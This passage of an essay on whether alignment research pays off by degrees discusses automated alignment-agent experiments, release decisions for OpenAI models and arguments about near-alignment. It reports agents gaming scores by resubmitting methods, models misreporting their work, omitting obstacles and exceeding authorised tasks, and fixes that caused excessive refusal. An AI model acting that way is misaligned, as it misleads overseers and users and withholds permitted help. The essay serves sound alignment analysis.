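The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents never saw.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20%. The best human idea was much closer to the agents' best, which did 20% better than it.

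The comparison gives the agents an advantage. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The comparison is therefore better evidence that trying many ideas works than that the agents have better ideas.

The agents' scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly. Averaged across the ten failures, they reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a run. The logarithmic rule would produce this if each doubling of attempts added a tenth of the final score, since the number of attempts doubles twice between the end of the first quarter and the end of the run. Many other curves would also fit, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

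These results partly fit the additive reading, because each fix improved a model without needing the other nine. But they also show that the count of ten problems is arbitrary, since a failure with one name can be several problems, and a narrow fix may solve only one of them. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on only one prompt-injection test, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests, it closed 2% and −12% of the gap, so the model got worse on one of them. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak test (jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) also produced almost no average improvement on related tests.

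### Ten failures at once

Nobody combined the ten fixes in one model, so the main experiment can't show whether they would interfere with each other. Chen and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which agents tried to reduce ten failures in the same model, but only three of these were on the original list: deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. The others included misinformation and harmful advice on self-harm.

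Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. They used Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. A method's score was the geometric mean of the gaps it closed on the failures it reduced, multiplied by the share of the ten failures it reduced. Closing 20% of the gap on all ten failures therefore scores 20, as does closing 40% on five of them and none on the other five.

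| Time | Best score so far, 32-billion model | Best score so far, 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| End of the first day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| End of the third day | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| End of the week | 21.6 | 38.7 |

On the smaller model, increasing the time twelvefold, from two hours to a day, added 5.9 points. The logarithmic rule would predict another 4.7 points from the sevenfold increase to a week, and the agents gained 4.5. On the larger model, the rule would predict a gain of 12.5 points over the rest of the week after the first day, but the agents gained 18.5, all by the third day. Two runs are too few to show which pattern is typical.

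Reducing one failure rarely made another significantly worse, and the best acceptable method for each model reduced all ten failures. The main obstacle was that the models became less helpful. On the smaller model, one method closed 53% of the gap on average, compared with 25% for the best acceptable method, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections.

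The ten failures therefore barely competed with each other, but reducing any of them could use up some of the same limited tolerance for refusals. A simple additive bundle has no such shared limit, so returns could diminish sooner than ten separate curves suggest, unless someone finds a method that doesn't make models more cautious.

The value of the winning method also depends heavily on how the failures combine. If they cause equal and separate harms, and harm falls in proportion to the audit scores, the winner on the smaller model removed about a quarter of the harm. If the benefit is the product of the ten shares, as in Kremer's formula, the same method achieved about one part in 4.5 million of the full benefit.

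Chen and colleagues also tried having a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to the setup AI companies may eventually rely on. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap across ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

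The early version had already received some alignment-related training. Sonnet 5 was also working directly towards the audit score used in the comparison, whereas Anthropic's full training has other aims. So 65% against 72% doesn't mean Sonnet 5 reproduced nine-tenths of Anthropic's alignment work.

Methods from the main experiment still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the ones the agents had trained. But those models are still far smaller than frontier models, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. These limits matter a great deal for Soares's argument, since he expects alignment to fail when capabilities change sharply.

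The experiments also cover only failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a test, and that their results might not apply to research whose quality is hard to judge. Even with measurable failures, they caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. If the hard core consists of failures that nobody can measure, automated research could solve every problem on the list without making progress on the hard core.

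### From many scores to one decision

Developers measure alignment by degrees, but they have to make a yes-or-no decision about releasing a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

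By contrast, OpenAI reported that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on disobeying restrictions, deceiving users, misbehaving in realistic work settings and several other kinds of failure, and no single number measures how aligned the model is.

Improving a model on one measure can also make it worse on another. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 was less prone to "laziness", or slacking off when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this greater persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions.

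Part of a developer's return on alignment work is all-or-nothing, because a model just below the bar for release earns no more from customers than one far below it. But OpenAI sets its own bar and can see roughly how far a model falls short. It is more like engineers with a half-built railway than mathematicians facing Fermat's last theorem, so paying to close a small remaining gap can be a very good investment.

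Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor on 17 November. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still had alignment failures. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the complaints about GPT-6.1. OpenAI seems to have judged the results as a whole, without requiring every measure to improve.

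The bar is therefore the point at which OpenAI accepts the remaining failures, but fewer failures would still mean less harm. Each misleading report can waste a user's time or money, so halving the number of these reports is valuable whether or not it changes a release decision.

### Is near-alignment worth nearly as much as alignment?

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives a reason to think that almost solving alignment could be worth almost nothing. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. For example, a powerful mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time.

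Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that this example only shows what happens when a component of value is missing completely. It is little evidence of what happens when every component is slightly wrong, which she thinks is the more likely result of training on large amounts of data. She points out that a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose.

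Under the product formula, both could be right about their own cases. Setting one of ten components to zero destroys all the value, while getting all ten 95% right preserves about 60% of it, as in the earlier example of ten tasks. The dispute is then about which kind of error AI training produces and whether small errors stay small.

Small errors may not stay small in a system that searches hard for the best option. If it ranks millions of plans using a slightly wrong measure of value, the top plan is likely to be one that the measure badly overestimates, because a large overestimate raises a plan's rank. An image generator avoids this problem because it produces typical faces, but a search for the image that a face detector scores highest can find one that looks nothing like a face. Grace's reply is therefore more convincing for AI systems that imitate people than for systems that optimise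 a learned goal without limit.

Yudkowsky's argument also concerns AI systems whose goals shape the whole future. A system that does what its users intend and lets them correct it doesn't need a complete description of human values. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano argues that such a system would help people find and fix its remaining flaws. He describes a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable behaviour, so developers wouldn't have to get the system exactly right.

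If Christiano is right, near-alignment is worth nearly as much as alignment, but returns can still be all-or-nothing because a system just inside the basin of attraction improves while one just outside it may drift away. The basin lowers the threshold for success from near perfection. This makes a given amount of effort more likely to succeed, but doesn't make the benefit build up evenly.

For present-day models, almost fixing a failure seems worth almost as much as the best available fix. Chen and colleagues audited four prompt-injection methods from different points in their ranking, on a scale where lower scores are safer. The untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5, and the best method scored 2.1. On deception, the mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the best 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. With so few methods, they couldn't tell whether the benefit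 had levelled off or was still growing slowly. These small models also couldn't turn a slight error into an irreversible one, so the results don't settle the dispute about much more capable systems.

### Shifting the odds of a single outcome

Even if alignment comes down to one outcome, such as whether people keep control of highly capable AI, effort can still change the odds by degrees. How much it changes them depends on why the outcome is uncertain.

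Fin Moorhouse's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (Forethought, 2026) gives the example of a campaign for a city council bill. If the council members are undecided, lobbying could easily change the result. If they will follow the mayor, who has probably already made up her mind, lobbying is less likely to matter. A campaigner who doesn't know the mayor's position might put the chance of success at 50% in both cases.

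Moorhouse credits the formal model to Carlo Leonardo Attubato. Let p be the true chance of success without the extra effort. The model assumes that each unit of effort adds the same amount, α, to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). One unit therefore raises the chance of success by about αp(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and almost zero when p is close to 0 or 1.

Someone who doesn't know p has to average this over their beliefs. If m is the mean of those beliefs:

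expected influence = α × [m(1 − m) − variance of beliefs about p]

A person who is certain that p is 0.5 has an expected influence of 0.25α. For someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, m is still 0.5, but the variance of 0.2025 reduces the expected influence to 0.0475α. Both people would give the same forecast, but extra effort is worth less than a fifth as much in the second case.

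| Belief about the true chance, with a mean of 50% | Expected influence, divided by α |
|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 0.25 |
| Between 5% and 95%, evenly spread in log-odds | 0.153 |
| Between 0.1% and 99.9%, evenly spread in log-odds | 0.072 |
| Either 5% or 95% | 0.0475 |
| Either 1% or 99% | 0.0099 |

The model gives one possible reason to focus on the intermediate scenario in Anthropic's *Core Views*. Suppose the three scenarios are equally likely, and the chance of success is 95% in the optimistic one, 50% in the intermediate one and 5% in the pessimistic one. The intermediate scenario then has a third of the probability but accounts for 72% of the expected influence. These chances are illustrative, and Anthropic doesn't give any.

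Moorhouse applied the model to humanity's survival and to its flourishing, by which he means reaching a mostly great future if it survives. With his best-guess beliefs, uncertainty about the true chance of flourishing reduces the expected influence of work on it by about 60%. He thinks the reduction is smaller for survival, because people know more about it, so accounting for uncertainty makes work on survival look about twice as promising relative to work on flourishing.

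He doesn't offer the model as a general way to compare problems. It applies only when there is a meaningful true chance of success and a unit of effort shifts the log-odds by roughly the same amount whatever that chance is. In practice, α can vary enormously between problems, and even between units of effort on the same problem. He is also cautious about drawing large conclusions from categories as abstract as survival and flourishing, and considers a twofold change small compared with the other uncertainties.

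The assumption about α is especially important for alignment, because a hidden threshold violates it. After 100 units of effort in the standard example, the problem is either solved or not, so the true chance of success is either 1 or 0. The variance is then 0.25, and Moorhouse's formula gives an expected influence of zero. But ten more units would raise the chance of success by one percentage point, because D might lie between 100 and 110. So if extra work could still reach a threshold, believing that alignment is probably either very easy or nearly impossible is a weaker reason to give up on it than the formula implies.
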